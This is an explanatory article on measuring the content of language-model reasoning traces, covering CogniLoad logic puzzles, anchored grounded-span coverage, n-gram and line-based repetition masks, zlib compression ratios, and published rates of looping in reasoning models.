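# Measuring grounded, repeated and prompt-copied text in language-model reasoning traces

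## Reasoning traces and why their contents are measured

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes after it receives a problem and before it gives a final answer. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, distinguish the query, which is everything the model receives, from the trace and the answer. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have trained many models to write long traces that include hesitation, backtracking and second attempts. It is not unusual for a trace for one puzzle to run to ten thousand tokens, which are units of text that are usually a word or a piece of a word. Some developers hide the trace and report only its length. When the trace is available, researchers can measure how much of it is work on the problem and how much repeats earlier lines or copies the question.

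A language model computes each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers, which limits the computation behind any single token. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning is a kind of search, in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results so far, and that a single pass cannot carry out a search of arbitrary length. A model can get around this limit by writing down partial results, which later passes take as input, so a hard problem can use more passes than an easy one. Nwadike and colleagues call this externalized reasoning, because an observer can inspect, check or reuse the steps. Their argument explains why a trace can be useful, but gives no reason to think that every token in it is useful.

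### CogniLoad, a benchmark of bookkeeping puzzles

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025), in *CogniLoad*, describe a program that generates logic puzzles of a single family. Each puzzle gives the initial state of several people (clothes, hair colour, location, what they last ate or read), then a sequence of conditional updates, then a question about one person. Here is their own example, reworded and cut down to two people and two updates, with a question about gloves where the original asks about socks:

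- Initial state: Brent wears green socks and purple gloves, and last listened to classical music. Anthony wears purple socks and yellow gloves, and last listened to disco.
- Update 1: People wearing green socks listen to electronic music.
- Update 2: People who wear purple gloves and last listened to classical music put on yellow gloves.
- Question: What colour are Brent's gloves?

Update 1 applies to Brent, so his last music becomes electronic. By the time of update 2 he still has the purple gloves but no longer the classical music, and the update passes him by. The answer is purple. Anyone who checks update 2 against the initial state gets yellow, which is why the prompt tells the model to work through the updates strictly in order. (The full puzzle has a third person, and update 2 presumably changes that person's gloves, since the generator rejects any update that changes nobody.)

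In symbols, let $S_t(p,c)$ be the value of category $c$ for person $p$ after update $t$. Every update then has the form

$$\forall p:\ \bigwedge_{c \in C_t} S_{t-1}(p,c)=v_{c,t}\ \Rightarrow\ \bigwedge_{c \in U_t} S_t(p,c)=u_{c,t}$$

A person who matches all the conditions in the set $C_t$ takes on all the new values in the set $U_t$. All their other values stay the same, a convention not stated in the prompt.

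Three settings control how hard a puzzle is. Task length $N$ is the number of updates, from 20 to 250. Intrinsic difficulty $d$, from 1 to 10, sets the number of people (never fewer than two), the number of categories, and the maximum number of conditions or changes in one update. The needle-to-hay ratio $\rho$ is the percentage of updates that change the person in the question. Kaiser and colleagues call these updates needles, and they call updates that change only other people hay. The settings make 140 combinations with 100 puzzles each, so a full run has 14,000 puzzles.

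Hay has the same form as a needle, and no update names the person it affects. A solver can tell whether an update matters to Brent only by checking its conditions against Brent's current state. Even a solver that makes no mistakes therefore has to check every update, which can fill its trace with mentions of hats and socks.

The closed vocabulary is important for automatic labelling because a program can look up every value in it. The task ontology, which lists the categories and values that a puzzle can mention, has twelve categories. Seven of them use the same ten colours, so "black" in a trace may describe a hat, hair or socks.

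To score the answer, the program looks for the right value in the last relevant sentence of the output and accepts a few variant spellings. Nothing earlier in the trace affects the score.

### What accuracy and length leave out

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B both scored 14 per cent on the puzzles with 250 updates. The latter is a small open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1. Error counts published by Kaiser and colleagues show that the two models failed mostly for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash was truncated on 280 of its 350 puzzles, meaning that it reached its token budget before giving an answer. It got 50 of the other 70 right. The DeepSeek model was truncated on 930 of 3,500 puzzles and got fewer than one in five of the rest right. The budget was 32,768 tokens for prompt and output together, so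 truncation depends partly on the test as well as on the model.

Accuracy also counts lucky guesses. At $d = 1$, the attribute in the question has three possible values, and the small DeepSeek model scored 31 per cent, about what guessing would give. On other benchmarks, a model may not need to search to answer correctly. Nwadike and colleagues cite a commonsense question about where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. A model can choose the option "populated areas" by word association alone.

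Token counts help with cost, but you can learn little about a trace's content from them. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) ran 25 models on CogniLoad in *Beyond Accuracy*. Three of the models averaged between 14,400 and 15,100 generated tokens per puzzle, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was 75 per cent accurate, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus 46 per cent and the small DeepSeek model 19 per cent.

Gemini's trace is hidden, but the other two are visible, and excerpts from them differ greatly. The DeepSeek model garbles an update from the puzzle and then repeats "wearing a green hat and" dozens of times. Phi-4-reasoning-plus quotes each update in full and compares it with the state of a man called Alexander, a slow but sensible method. After expressing uncertainty about the colour of Alexander's underwear, it goes through about fifty rules one at a time, noting that each "didn't" change it, and goes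 through them again a few lines later.

An excerpt from a third open model, LG's EXAONE-Deep-32B, is harder to judge. The model has already worked out that Anna is at the port, but it repeatedly rechecks whether updates 30, 34 or 38 moved her. Rechecking like this could catch a mistake, unlike the text about green hats, but a token count does not distinguish between them.

### Four questions about a trace

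Lee and Hockenmaier found that researchers used the same words for different things, and grouped the criteria for a good trace into four types. A single step can fail several of these at once, so they are separate tests rather than categories of steps. The Brent puzzle gives an example of each.

*Groundedness* asks whether a step is true to the query. "Brent starts with yellow gloves" fails, because the puzzle gives him purple ones.

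*Validity* means that a step is free of error, usually in the sense that it follows from the steps before it or at least does not contradict them. Suppose a trace applies update 1 and then continues, "Update 2 applies to Brent, so he puts on yellow gloves." Even if every fact about the initial state is correct, the inference is still wrong.

A step has *coherence* if earlier steps supply what it needs. If a trace opens with "Brent no longer listens to classical music, so update 2 does not apply," the conclusion is correct, but the reader can't tell why the music changed. Lee and Hockenmaier concede that coherence is the most subjective of the four criteria, because annotators disagree about which obvious steps a writer may skip.

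A step has *utility* if it helps to reach the correct answer. "Anthony wears purple socks, so update 1 does not affect him" is true and well reasoned, but it does not help answer a question about Brent. Some researchers measure utility by comparing a step with a known solution, others by estimating how likely a model is to reach the right answer from that point on.

In practice, a trace can meet one criterion and fail another. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which human annotators marked the errors. On Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, the share of invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8 per cent. Nwadike and colleagues discuss a separate property, faithfulness, which is whether the written steps actually produced the answer. Even a trace whose steps are all valid can be an after-the-fact justification.

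Methods based on word matching use "grounded" in a much weaker sense than Lee and Hockenmaier's (2025) survey does. In the labels of Kaiser and colleagues, a grounded span is a stretch of trace around a mention of task material, such as "yellow" close to "gloves", whether or not the mention is true. "Brent starts with yellow gloves" therefore counts as grounded under the word-matching rule but ungrounded under the survey's definition. Lee and Hockenmaier renamed their criterion "factuality" when they published the survey in November 2025, which makes the difference easier to see.

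Surface labels come closer to measuring utility than any of the other three criteria. Lee and Hockenmaier link utility to informativeness, and describe a redundant step as one that can be removed without affecting the reasoning. A fortieth mention of a green hat is redundant in that sense, and a program can find it without understanding it, but no comparable method works for validity.

### Why researchers want fixed rules

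Human annotators could interpret the traces better than a word-matching rule can, but there are too many traces for any team to read. Kaiser and colleagues had 142,800 CogniLoad traces from the twelve models whose reasoning they could read, and the average trace lengths imply about 1.3 billion generated tokens in total.

A language model could label the text in a trace, and many researchers do use models as judges. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* introduces *ReasonEval*, which uses language models to score steps for validity and redundancy, because scoring only final results can hide logical errors and unnecessary steps. This is more ambitious than measuring repeated words. But the scores depend on the judge, so a later team with a newer judge or a different prompt may get different numbers from the same traces. A fixed rule gives the same labels every time, and a reader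 who doubts a label can look up exactly why a token received it.

Judges also make mistakes. Sun, Zuo and colleagues warn in *FACT-E* that a model evaluating its own reasoning may confidently judge it coherent even when one step does not follow from another. They address this by perturbing the steps under controlled conditions, so their warning gives little support to word matching in particular. Lee and Hockenmaier add that an evaluator good at one criterion may be poor at another. In one benchmark they examined, a model trained to tell whether one sentence supports another did well on groundedness but scored more than ten points below prompted language models on validity. They also point out that existing step-by-step metrics are poorly suited to long traces, because a wrong step that the model later corrects scores low on validity and utility, even though catching the mistake was the right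 thing to do.

Rules avoid these problems because they require much less. Most need only n-grams and masks. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens, so "Brent wears green socks" contains two 3-grams, "Brent wears green" and "wears green socks". A mask is a list of yes-or-no labels, one for each token. For the same phrase, a mask marking colour words is no, no, yes, no. Kaiser and colleagues use plain lower-case words as tokens here, keeping hyphenated ones such as "sci-fi" whole. This gives all models a common unit, and they then convert the results back into each model's own tokens.

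The rules match words without checking meaning, so they cannot distinguish a false sentence about Brent's gloves from a true one that uses the same words. CogniLoad would in principle allow a stricter check because its generator records every person's state after every update. Kaiser and colleagues suggest using that record to verify reasoning steps when training models. But someone would first have to convert free-form prose, including words like "wait" and "alternatively", into claims that a program can compare with the record, a step that word matching avoids.

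In the first version of *Beyond Accuracy* (February 2026), Kaiser and colleagues set out to break token efficiency, the number of correct answers per thousand generated tokens, into three causes that accuracy and length don't separate: how often runs finish, how often finished runs are correct, and how much a model writes for each unit of work in the puzzle. For the twelve models with open traces, they also used masks for task mentions, repetition and prompt copying to estimate how much of the text was signal.

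## Finding grounded spans with anchor words and windows

In February 2026 Kaiser and colleagues used CogniLoad's closed vocabulary to search traces for hats, colours, places and meals.

Looking up each value by itself would cause two kinds of mistake. Some values are also ordinary words, so the lookup would count "classical" in "a classical logic puzzle" as a music genre and "mystery" in "no mystery here" as a film genre, though neither phrase is about anyone in the puzzle. Other values fit more than one category, like the shared colours, or "thriller", which can be a film or a book. Anchored matching deals with both problems by counting a value only if an anchor word for its category appears nearby, such as "hat" near "black".

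### The procedure

For each trace, the program does the following:

1. It splits the text into plain lower-case words, which serve as its tokens.
2. It takes the pairs of category and value from the puzzle generator, such as hat and black, or location and port.
3. It finds every place where a value occurs, including variant spellings.
4. It checks the six tokens before each value and the six after it, and drops the value if none of them is an anchor for the category.
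5. If the value survives, the program marks it and all twelve tokens around it as grounded.

Grounded-span coverage is the share of the trace's tokens that the program has marked by the end. If $M$ is the set of positions of the anchored values, $L$ the number of tokens in the trace and $w$ the window on each side, then

$$G=\bigcup_{i\in M}\{i-w,\dots,i+w\},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{|G\cap\{1,\dots,L\}|}{L}$$

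with $w=6$. A token inside two windows counts once.

The variant spellings are necessary because models don't always copy the generator's spelling, which is sometimes wrong (it spells reggae "reaggea"). CogniLoad's answer scorer, which Kaiser and colleagues published with the benchmark, has such a list. It accepts "science fiction" for "sci-fi", "living room" for "livingroom" and "campground" for "camp". The scorer searches for strings of characters, so it needs a special rule to stop "fiction" from matching inside "non-fiction". Matching whole tokens avoids that problem because "non-fiction" is a single token, but "fiction" still matches inside "science fiction", which is two tokens.

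Most anchors are the name of the thing or a verb that goes with it. Anchors for locations include the prepositions "at" and "in". The answer scorer uses comparable lists to find the sentence that states the final answer: "hair" for hair colour, "glove" and "wear" for gloves, "eat" and "ate" for food, and "watch", "watched" and "movie" for films.

### Two sentences worked by hand

In a trace about Anna's whereabouts, EXAONE-Deep-32B writes "Therefore, after statement 2, she's at the port." The next sentence begins "Wait, but let me check if". "Port" is a location, and the anchor "at" is two tokens before it, so the mention counts. If "she's" and "2" are one token each, the window extends six tokens back to "after" and six tokens forward to "if". It marks every token in the first sentence except "Therefore", along with six tokens in the second sentence that contain no fact about Anna.

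Marking the neighbouring words is still reasonable, because a value alone is not a piece of reasoning. Earlier in the same excerpt, the model copies statement 30, which ends with people colouring their hair black, and then writes its verdict, "No." That verdict is the only reasoning in the passage, and the program marks it only because it follows "black".

When a sentence contains several values, their windows can overlap. One sentence generated by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is "Veronica is wearing a black hat, a purple pant, and blue underwear." Its twelve tokens include three colours, in positions 5, 8 and 11. Three separate windows would mark 39 tokens, but these overlapping windows mark only 19, covering the whole sentence, two tokens before it and five after it.

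The same sentence shows that an anchor can match a colour that belongs to another garment. "Purple" stands two tokens after "hat", so it qualifies as a hat colour as well as a trouser colour. If each garment can be any of the three colours, the rule accepts eight of the nine possible pairings. It rejects only black underwear, because "underwear" is seven tokens away from "black". The extra matches don't change coverage, since the window is centred on the colour whichever garment supplied the anchor. But counting matches would greatly overstate how often a trace discusses hats.

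### How the window sets the score

One anchored mention marks $2w+1$ tokens, which is 13 when $w=6$. A trace with an anchored mention every 13 tokens is therefore fully covered, even though the mentions themselves make up less than 8 per cent of it. Covering a 10,000-token trace takes 770 evenly spaced mentions when $w=6$, 1,429 when $w=3$ and 400 when $w=12$.

When mentions are evenly spaced, with a distance $g$ from one to the next, the coverage is $(2w+1)/g$, capped at 1. The table gives some values.

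| One mention every | Window of 3 | Window of 6 | Window of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 tokens | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 13 tokens | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 tokens | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| 50 tokens | 14% | 26% | 50% |

Real mentions are not evenly spaced. If each token instead has an independent probability $p$ of being an anchored value, the expected coverage away from the ends of the trace is $1-(1-p)^{13}$, because a token is left unmarked only if none of the 13 positions around it holds such a value. With $p=1/13$, the expected coverage is 65 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for evenly spaced values. To reach 95 per cent, about one token in five must be an anchored value. Two traces with the same number of mentions can have quite different coverage, depending on whether the mentions are bunched or spread out.

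The window also sets both how far away an anchor may be and how much text the program marks once it finds one. In the Veronica sentence, a window of 3 would mark 13 tokens and accept five of the nine pairings, while a window of 12 would mark 31 tokens and accept all nine. The program could use separate settings, such as a short distance for anchors and a longer one for marking, which would reduce false pairings without losing verdicts like "No."

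The choice of window hardly matters where values are close together. Phi-4-reasoning-plus copies update 58, which is 44 tokens long and contains eight values, including yellow underwear and pop music. The largest gap between neighbouring values is eight tokens. A window of 6 marks the whole update, and even a window of 3 marks all but one token. The choice makes a real difference only in the looser prose between quotations, where a model is more likely to be drawing conclusions.

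### What the rule marks by mistake

Copied updates like that one are the most common kind of false positive. The generator fills updates with task values, so a model that only recited updates would have close to perfect coverage. So would the small DeepSeek model's loop of "wearing a green hat and", which has an anchored value every five tokens. Coverage alone cannot distinguish these cases from real work, which is why there are masks for repetition and prompt copying.

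The location anchors are too permissive. "At" and "in" are among the most frequent words in English, so a place name will often have one within six tokens by chance. In "the park is not mentioned in this update", the word "in" doesn't place anyone in the park, but the rule still accepts "park" as grounded. This probably does little harm in CogniLoad, where "port" and "castle" almost always mean places in the puzzle. The colours need a stricter test, and anchors such as "hat" and "socks" provide it because they are far rarer than "in".

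Text beside a value also counts as grounded, whatever it is about. For example, "Wait, but let me check if" counts when it is next to a value, and "I'm so confused now" would count if it followed the name of a place. Such text adds most to coverage when mentions are isolated, because each mention then adds up to twelve neighbouring words.

A false statement about the right object also counts as grounded. While checking update 58, Phi-4-reasoning-plus first writes "yes, underwear is yellow?" and eventually concludes that Alexander's underwear is gray. Both statements count because each contains a colour next to "underwear". "The hat is black" and "the hat is not black" also both count.

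### What the rule misses

A value can go unmatched when a pronoun replaces its anchor word. In the same passage, Phi-4-reasoning-plus writes that update 7 turned the underwear yellow, that rule 8 "changed it to gray", and that rule 9 left it alone. With "underwear" as the anchor, the first "gray" has no match because the nearest "underwear" on either side is nine tokens away. The windows of neighbouring colours cover most of the gap, so only five tokens are lost here, but a trace that used pronouns throughout would lose many more.

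Inferences that name no value are a bigger problem. The model's run of "didn't" for updates 11 to 56 takes 138 tokens, counting "didn't" as one, and contains no colours. The program fully covers the recited update just before this passage but marks none of the passage itself, and a window of 12 would reach only its last five tokens. The passage is long-winded, but it is about the puzzle. A repetition mask would remove much of it from the signal anyway, so the final label may not be far wrong. However, a shorter and better inference, such as "so this rule does not apply to him", can also go unmarked if it is far from any value.

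Abbreviations and symbols also cause misses. A model might keep a table of states with "H: blk, S: grn", or write $h_7=h_6$ to say that a hat stayed the same after update 7. The word list would match neither unless someone had added them by hand. This can bias comparisons between models. If two models do the same bookkeeping, one in full sentences and the other in shorthand, the one that writes full sentences gets the higher coverage.

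The two kinds of error do not cancel out, because false positives raise the score of traces that recite the puzzle, while false negatives lower the score of traces that summarise it. Coverage is most useful when it is very low, since a long CogniLoad trace in ordinary English that rarely mentions a hat, a meal or a place has probably lost track of the puzzle. High coverage is much weaker evidence that a trace is following the puzzle, because a trace can easily reach it in many ways.

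### Checking quotations word for word

A simpler test is whether a quotation occurs in its source. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses this test on language models given accident narratives from the US National Transportation Safety Board. The models had to list safety concepts, such as hazards and consequences, and support them with passages copied word for word. The grounding rate is the share of the passages a model supplies that appear exactly in the narrative.

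On 300 narratives, SmolLM2, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters, had a rate of 51.8 per cent when the prompt contained one worked example. The rate was 54.0 per cent with four fixed examples and 59.5 per cent with four chosen for their similarity to the narrative. With no examples, the model produced no usable passages, so the rate was undefined. By contrast, a reasoning trace without task values has zero coverage, because the denominator is the length of the trace, not the number of attempts at evidence.

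An exact match is hard to dispute and, unlike an anchored mention, does not depend on a window or a list of anchors. But Nanyonga and colleagues point out that it proves only that the words are in the source, not that they support the concept. A passage with no exact match may be an invention or a faithful paraphrase.

Their results for a second model, Qwen3-8B, on 35 of the narratives illustrate the first warning. Concept F1 in the table combines, on a scale from 0 to 100, the share of the model's concepts that were right and the share of the experts' concepts that it found.

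| Examples in the prompt | Passages found word for word | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 46.3 |
| Four, chosen by similarity | 75.5% | 48.6 |
| Four, fixed | 74.9% | 49.9 |
| One | 70.4% | 51.4 |

Ranking the four prompts from most to fewest exact quotations also ranks them from worst to best concepts. For SmolLM2, however, the two measures rose together across the three prompts with examples. With so few narratives and only four prompts, the inverse relationship may well be due to chance, but it is enough to rule out using the grounding rate as a stand-in for accuracy.

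Exact matching would also miss most of the reasoning in a trace. A substring check would find the updates that Phi-4-reasoning-plus copies in full, but it could miss a conclusion such as "so current underwear is gray", which may not appear anywhere in the prompt. Anchored matching accepts this conclusion because the value and its anchor only have to be near each other.

### Matching by meaning

Richer matchers are designed to recognise the same fact in different words. To score concepts, Nanyonga and colleagues ranked possible matches between the model's list and the experts' list by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The ranking had no cut-off, and reviewers decided which matches to accept. They could reject a match between phrases that shared words but referred to different events or phases of flight, which a six-token window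 could not distinguish. This took 2,225 separate decisions on concepts for 1,200 short outputs. Reviewing 142,800 long traces at a similar rate would be impractical.

A language model can also do the matching. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) describes a way to train models in abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for a set of observations. One of its metrics, Evidence Coverage, has Google's Gemini 3 Flash list every detail in the observations and mark whether the trace explicitly addresses it. The score is the share of details addressed.

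Grounded-span coverage is the share of the *trace* that lies near task material, while Evidence Coverage is the share of the *task material* that the trace addresses. A trace that addressed every observation once and then continued for 9,000 tokens without returning to the task material would have full Evidence Coverage but very low grounded-span coverage. A trace that kept repeating a point about one green hat would have high grounded-span coverage but low Evidence Coverage. The two measures would work well together. In CogniLoad, Evidence Coverage would not need a judge, because the generator already supplies the list of details to check. In an open task, the judge writes that list, and a different judge may split the same observation into three details instead of two.

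Lee and Hockenmaier describe an intermediate method, the cross-encoder, which is a neural network that reads two sentences together and estimates whether one follows from the other. Used on a trace and its prompt, it tests whether a claim is true rather than whether it mentions the right words, so it can accept a paraphrase and reject a false claim that uses the prompt's wording.

### What a task needs, and substitutes for the ontology

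Anchored matching works in CogniLoad because the generator draws every value from a closed list and the category appears right beside the value in the puzzles ("a gray shirt", "a sci-fi book"). In a task without closed lists, the program has nothing to look up. If the category doesn't appear beside the value, the program has no anchors, which is acceptable only if the values are distinctive enough to match without them. The traces must also be in ordinary words, in a language that the lists cover.

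Logic-grid puzzles such as those in ZebraLogic already have most of this. Kaiser and colleagues added ZebraLogic in their May 2026 revision, which also covers ProofWriter, a benchmark of short deductive proofs, and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Anchored matching would have needed a separate word list for each of these. The compression measure that replaced it needs no ontology, which Kaiser and colleagues give as the reason it is available on all four benchmarks.

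In mathematics, the natural substitute is a list of quantities: the numbers in the problem and the intermediate results of a reference solution, with units or nouns as anchors ("12" near "apples"). The intermediate results could come from the annotated calculations in GSM8K's solutions, which Kaiser and colleagues already use to count arithmetic operations. Small numbers would produce many false matches, because "2" may be a quantity or the number of a step. A more serious problem is that a model may solve the problem by a different route, and its correct intermediate results would be missing from the list. Similarly, Lee and Hockenmaier note that rule-based methods that treat each step as a link between two known entities work for arithmetic word problems but may not carry over to more complex mathematics or to commonsense questions, where there is no obvious graph to match against.

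Grounded spans are probably easier to find in code. A parser can list the files, functions and variables in a repository, and a name like `parse_config_file` hardly needs an anchor, though generic names such as `data` or `run` still would. *AgentLTL* (2026) presents a framework for checking the recorded runs of AI agents that use tools, including a grounding test for runs on code repositories. It sorts each run by whether the answer is correct and whether it is grounded, then measures how well "ungrounded" identifies incorrect answers. It also compares the test with language-model judges, some with access to the trace and some without. A model may give a correct but ungrounded answer because it remembers a well-known repository from its training, which is presumably why *AgentLTL* breaks its results down by popularity. CogniLoad traces could be sorted the same way because they already have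 an answer key, but coverage is a percentage, so someone would first have to choose the level at which a trace counts as grounded.

Open questions have no parser or generator to supply a list of anchor words. If the model answers from documents in the prompt, a program can extract names, dates and figures from them, or ask the model for quotations and check them word for word against the documents. If there are no documents, a person or another model has to list the relevant facts before matching, and the result depends on who wrote the list.

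## Finding repetition with repeated lines, n-grams and compression

Loops such as "wearing a green hat and" count as grounded. The February version of *Beyond Accuracy*, by Kaiser and colleagues, therefore uses a second mask that marks repeated text regardless of its content.

### Two rules joined by "or"

The program builds the mask as follows:

1. It splits the trace into lines and normalises each one, so that trivial differences in form do not hide a match.
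2. It marks every token in a line that occurs more than once.
3. It counts every 8-gram in the trace and marks all eight tokens of any that occurs more than once.
4. It labels a token repetitive if either rule has marked it.

In symbols, let $x_1,\dots,x_L$ be the tokens, $\ell(i)$ the normalised line that contains token $i$, and $c(\cdot)$ the number of times a line or an 8-gram occurs in the trace. Token $i$ is repetitive if

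$$c(\ell(i))\ge 2\quad\text{or}\quad c(x_j\dots x_{j+7})\ge 2\ \text{ for some } j\in\{i-7,\dots,i\}$$

The green-hat loop repeats a unit of five tokens. Two copies make ten tokens and contain no repeated 8-gram, because a repeat would start five tokens after the first occurrence and need at least thirteen tokens in all. Once the third copy is complete, the rule marks all fifteen tokens.

The rule catches only identical wording. EXAONE-Deep-32B's sentence "Therefore, after statement 2, she's at the port" has eight tokens, so the rule would catch it if the model wrote it twice. If the second version began with "So" instead of "Therefore", the two would share only seven tokens, and the rule would miss both unless the word after "port" also matched.

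The mask also misses repetition in numbered lists. Phi-4-reasoning-plus writes "rule 11 didn't, rule 12 didn't" and continues up to rule 56. Any eight consecutive tokens in this run include at least two rule numbers, so no 8-gram occurs twice. The mask can catch this list only because the model repeats it a few lines later, and only where the wording is the same.

CogniLoad's stock phrases cause the opposite error. The condition "and which most recently watched a mystery movie" is eight tokens long. A model that quotes two updates containing it has repeated an 8-gram, even though the updates say different things. Because the number of film genres is limited, a trace that quotes dozens of updates will probably contain many of these matches.

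### Which copy is the repeat?

The February paper describes the line rule in two ways. In the main text, the rule marks a line that "repeats verbatim later", but in the appendix it marks every occurrence. Suppose a trace contains the line "So Anna is at the port." three times, once when the model works it out and twice when it checks. The table compares the two descriptions with a third rule, which leaves the first copy unmarked.

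| Rule | First copy | Second copy | Third copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text, read literally | marked | marked | kept |
| Appendix | marked | marked | marked |
| Spare the first copy | kept | marked | marked |

Both published versions mark the first copy, which is the useful one. The main text's version still leaves one copy of the conclusion in the signal, while the appendix's version removes every copy. The difference is negligible in a loop of a hundred copies. It matters most when a model reasonably states a result, checks it once and restates it.

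Older measures of repetition mostly leave one copy of the repeated text uncounted. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traces research on repetitive output back to 2018 and credits Ari Holtzman and colleagues with bringing wide attention to "neural text degeneration" in 2020. A common measure is the repeated n-gram rate, which is one minus the ratio of distinct n-grams to total n-grams, so an n-gram that occurs five times adds four repeats. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that earlier work identified duplicated training text as a main cause of repetitive output. Developers therefore also filter duplicates out of training data, normally keeping one copy of each text.

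The line rule adds almost nothing for lines of eight or more tokens. When such a line is repeated, it consists entirely of repeated 8-grams, and the 8-gram rule already marks every occurrence of those. The line rule therefore makes a difference only for shorter lines, and Kaiser and colleagues state no minimum length.

Many models put their verdicts on short lines. One published excerpt has "So no." on a line of its own, and EXAONE-Deep-32B writes "No." after one update and "Not relevant." after another. If a model rejects two updates with "So no.", the line rule marks both lines as repeated, even though the conclusions are about different updates. The rule would again exclude from the signal the "No." that counted as grounded because it stood next to "black", if the model used it twice. Two hundred such two-token verdicts make up only 4 per cent of a 10,000-token trace, but in a passage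 that otherwise consists of quoted updates, they may be the only tokens that record a decision. Dropping the line rule would fix this and miss little repetition, because the 8-gram rule would still catch short lines that recur in the same order.

### The compression ratio

Compression measures repetition without a list of lines or a choice of *n*. The program library zlib, which many file formats use, works through a text from start to finish. When a string of at least three bytes has occurred recently, zlib can replace it with a short pointer that gives the distance back and the length to copy. It then assigns the shortest codes to the most frequent symbols. Kaiser and colleagues define the compression ratio as

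$$\sigma_c=\min\left(1,\ \frac{|\mathrm{zlib}(\text{trace})|}{|\text{trace}|}\right)$$

with both sizes in bytes of UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. The cap of 1 matters only for very short texts, where zlib's fixed overhead can make the output longer than the input.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 bytes of sensible text, which zlib reduces to 3,500, and then repeats one phrase for another 50,000 bytes. One pointer can cover up to 258 bytes, so the loop needs about 200 pointers and adds at most a few hundred bytes. The ratio falls from 0.35 to about 0.06. Because zlib stores the first copy of the phrase like any other text and needs almost no space for later copies, compression in effect does not count the first copy as repetition, whereas both versions of the line rule do.

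Compression also detects the numbered list that the 8-gram rule misses, because zlib encodes each new item as little more than a pointer to the previous "rule … didn't" and the digits that changed.

However, ordinary English compresses well because common words and letter patterns recur, and CogniLoad traces have an especially small vocabulary. A ratio of 0.35 therefore does not mean that 65 per cent of the text is repetition. The ratio is also a single number for the whole trace, so unlike a mask, it does not show which tokens lowered it.

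Length also affects the ratio. At the start of a trace, the compressor has no earlier text to refer back to, so a short trace gets a higher ratio than a longer one in the same style. In Kaiser and colleagues' results, giving long traces more weight lowers the average ratio for all twelve models. Loops probably cause most of the small DeepSeek model's drop from 0.175 to 0.052. But the average also drops, from 0.250 to 0.234, for GLM-Z1-32B, which almost always finished within its budget.

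Another limit is that zlib can refer back only about 32 kilobytes. The update that Phi-4-reasoning-plus copies in full is about 250 bytes long, so 150 updates of that length come to about 37 kilobytes. If a model quoted all 150 and then started again from the first, each original would be slightly too far back for zlib to match. It would still find the stock phrases, but it would miss the repetition of whole updates. The 8-gram rule has no such limit. A compressor with a longer window would fix the problem, but its ratios would not be comparable with those from zlib.

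### How often reasoning models loop

The masks label a second copy as repetition, but a second copy is far from enough to show that a model is stuck. Studies of looping use much stricter criteria. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some 30-gram occurs at least 20 times. A repeating five-token unit meets that condition after 125 tokens, while a repeating 100-token paragraph meets it only after 1,930.

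They tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, with 20 responses to each problem at each temperature. Temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is. At temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, the model always takes the most likely token. All the models looped at low temperatures. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of Qwen looped in 76 per cent of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B, whose developers trained it on the output of QwQ-32B, looped in 30 per cent of its responses, compared with 4 per cent for QwQ-32B. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 per cent of its responses to hard problems and 13 per cent of its responses to easy ones.

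Raising the temperature largely removed the loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer responses than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of decimal places and the Tower of Hanoi. They count a numerical loop when a sequence of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total, a threshold that works because no problem requires more than 500 digits. They count a statement loop when a group of sentences recurs more than a set number of times. The table gives some of their results. The open models were run at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty.

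| Model | AIME 2025, all loops | LoopBench, numerical | LoopBench, statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.7% | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3.3% | 29.9% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 0% | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking mode | 0% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
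| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking mode | 0% | 4.4% | 0.3% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 3.3 per cent is a single loop. The LoopBench columns are more informative. Numerical loops occur in every type of model, while statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models. The two closed models in the table, both from 2025, looped far less than the open ones but still looped sometimes.

The two studies disagree about whether larger models loop less. Duan and colleagues find no significant link between looping and a model's size, or between looping and whether it learned from a teacher model. In their data, the total looping rate falls from 62 to 56 to 50 per cent across the DeepSeek distillations of Qwen with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which fits what Pipis and colleagues found. But the three Qwen3 models show no such trend, and a newer DeepSeek distillation with 8 billion parameters looped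 about half as often as the Qwen3 model of the same size. Larger models probably loop less within a family, but how developers train a model may matter more than its size.

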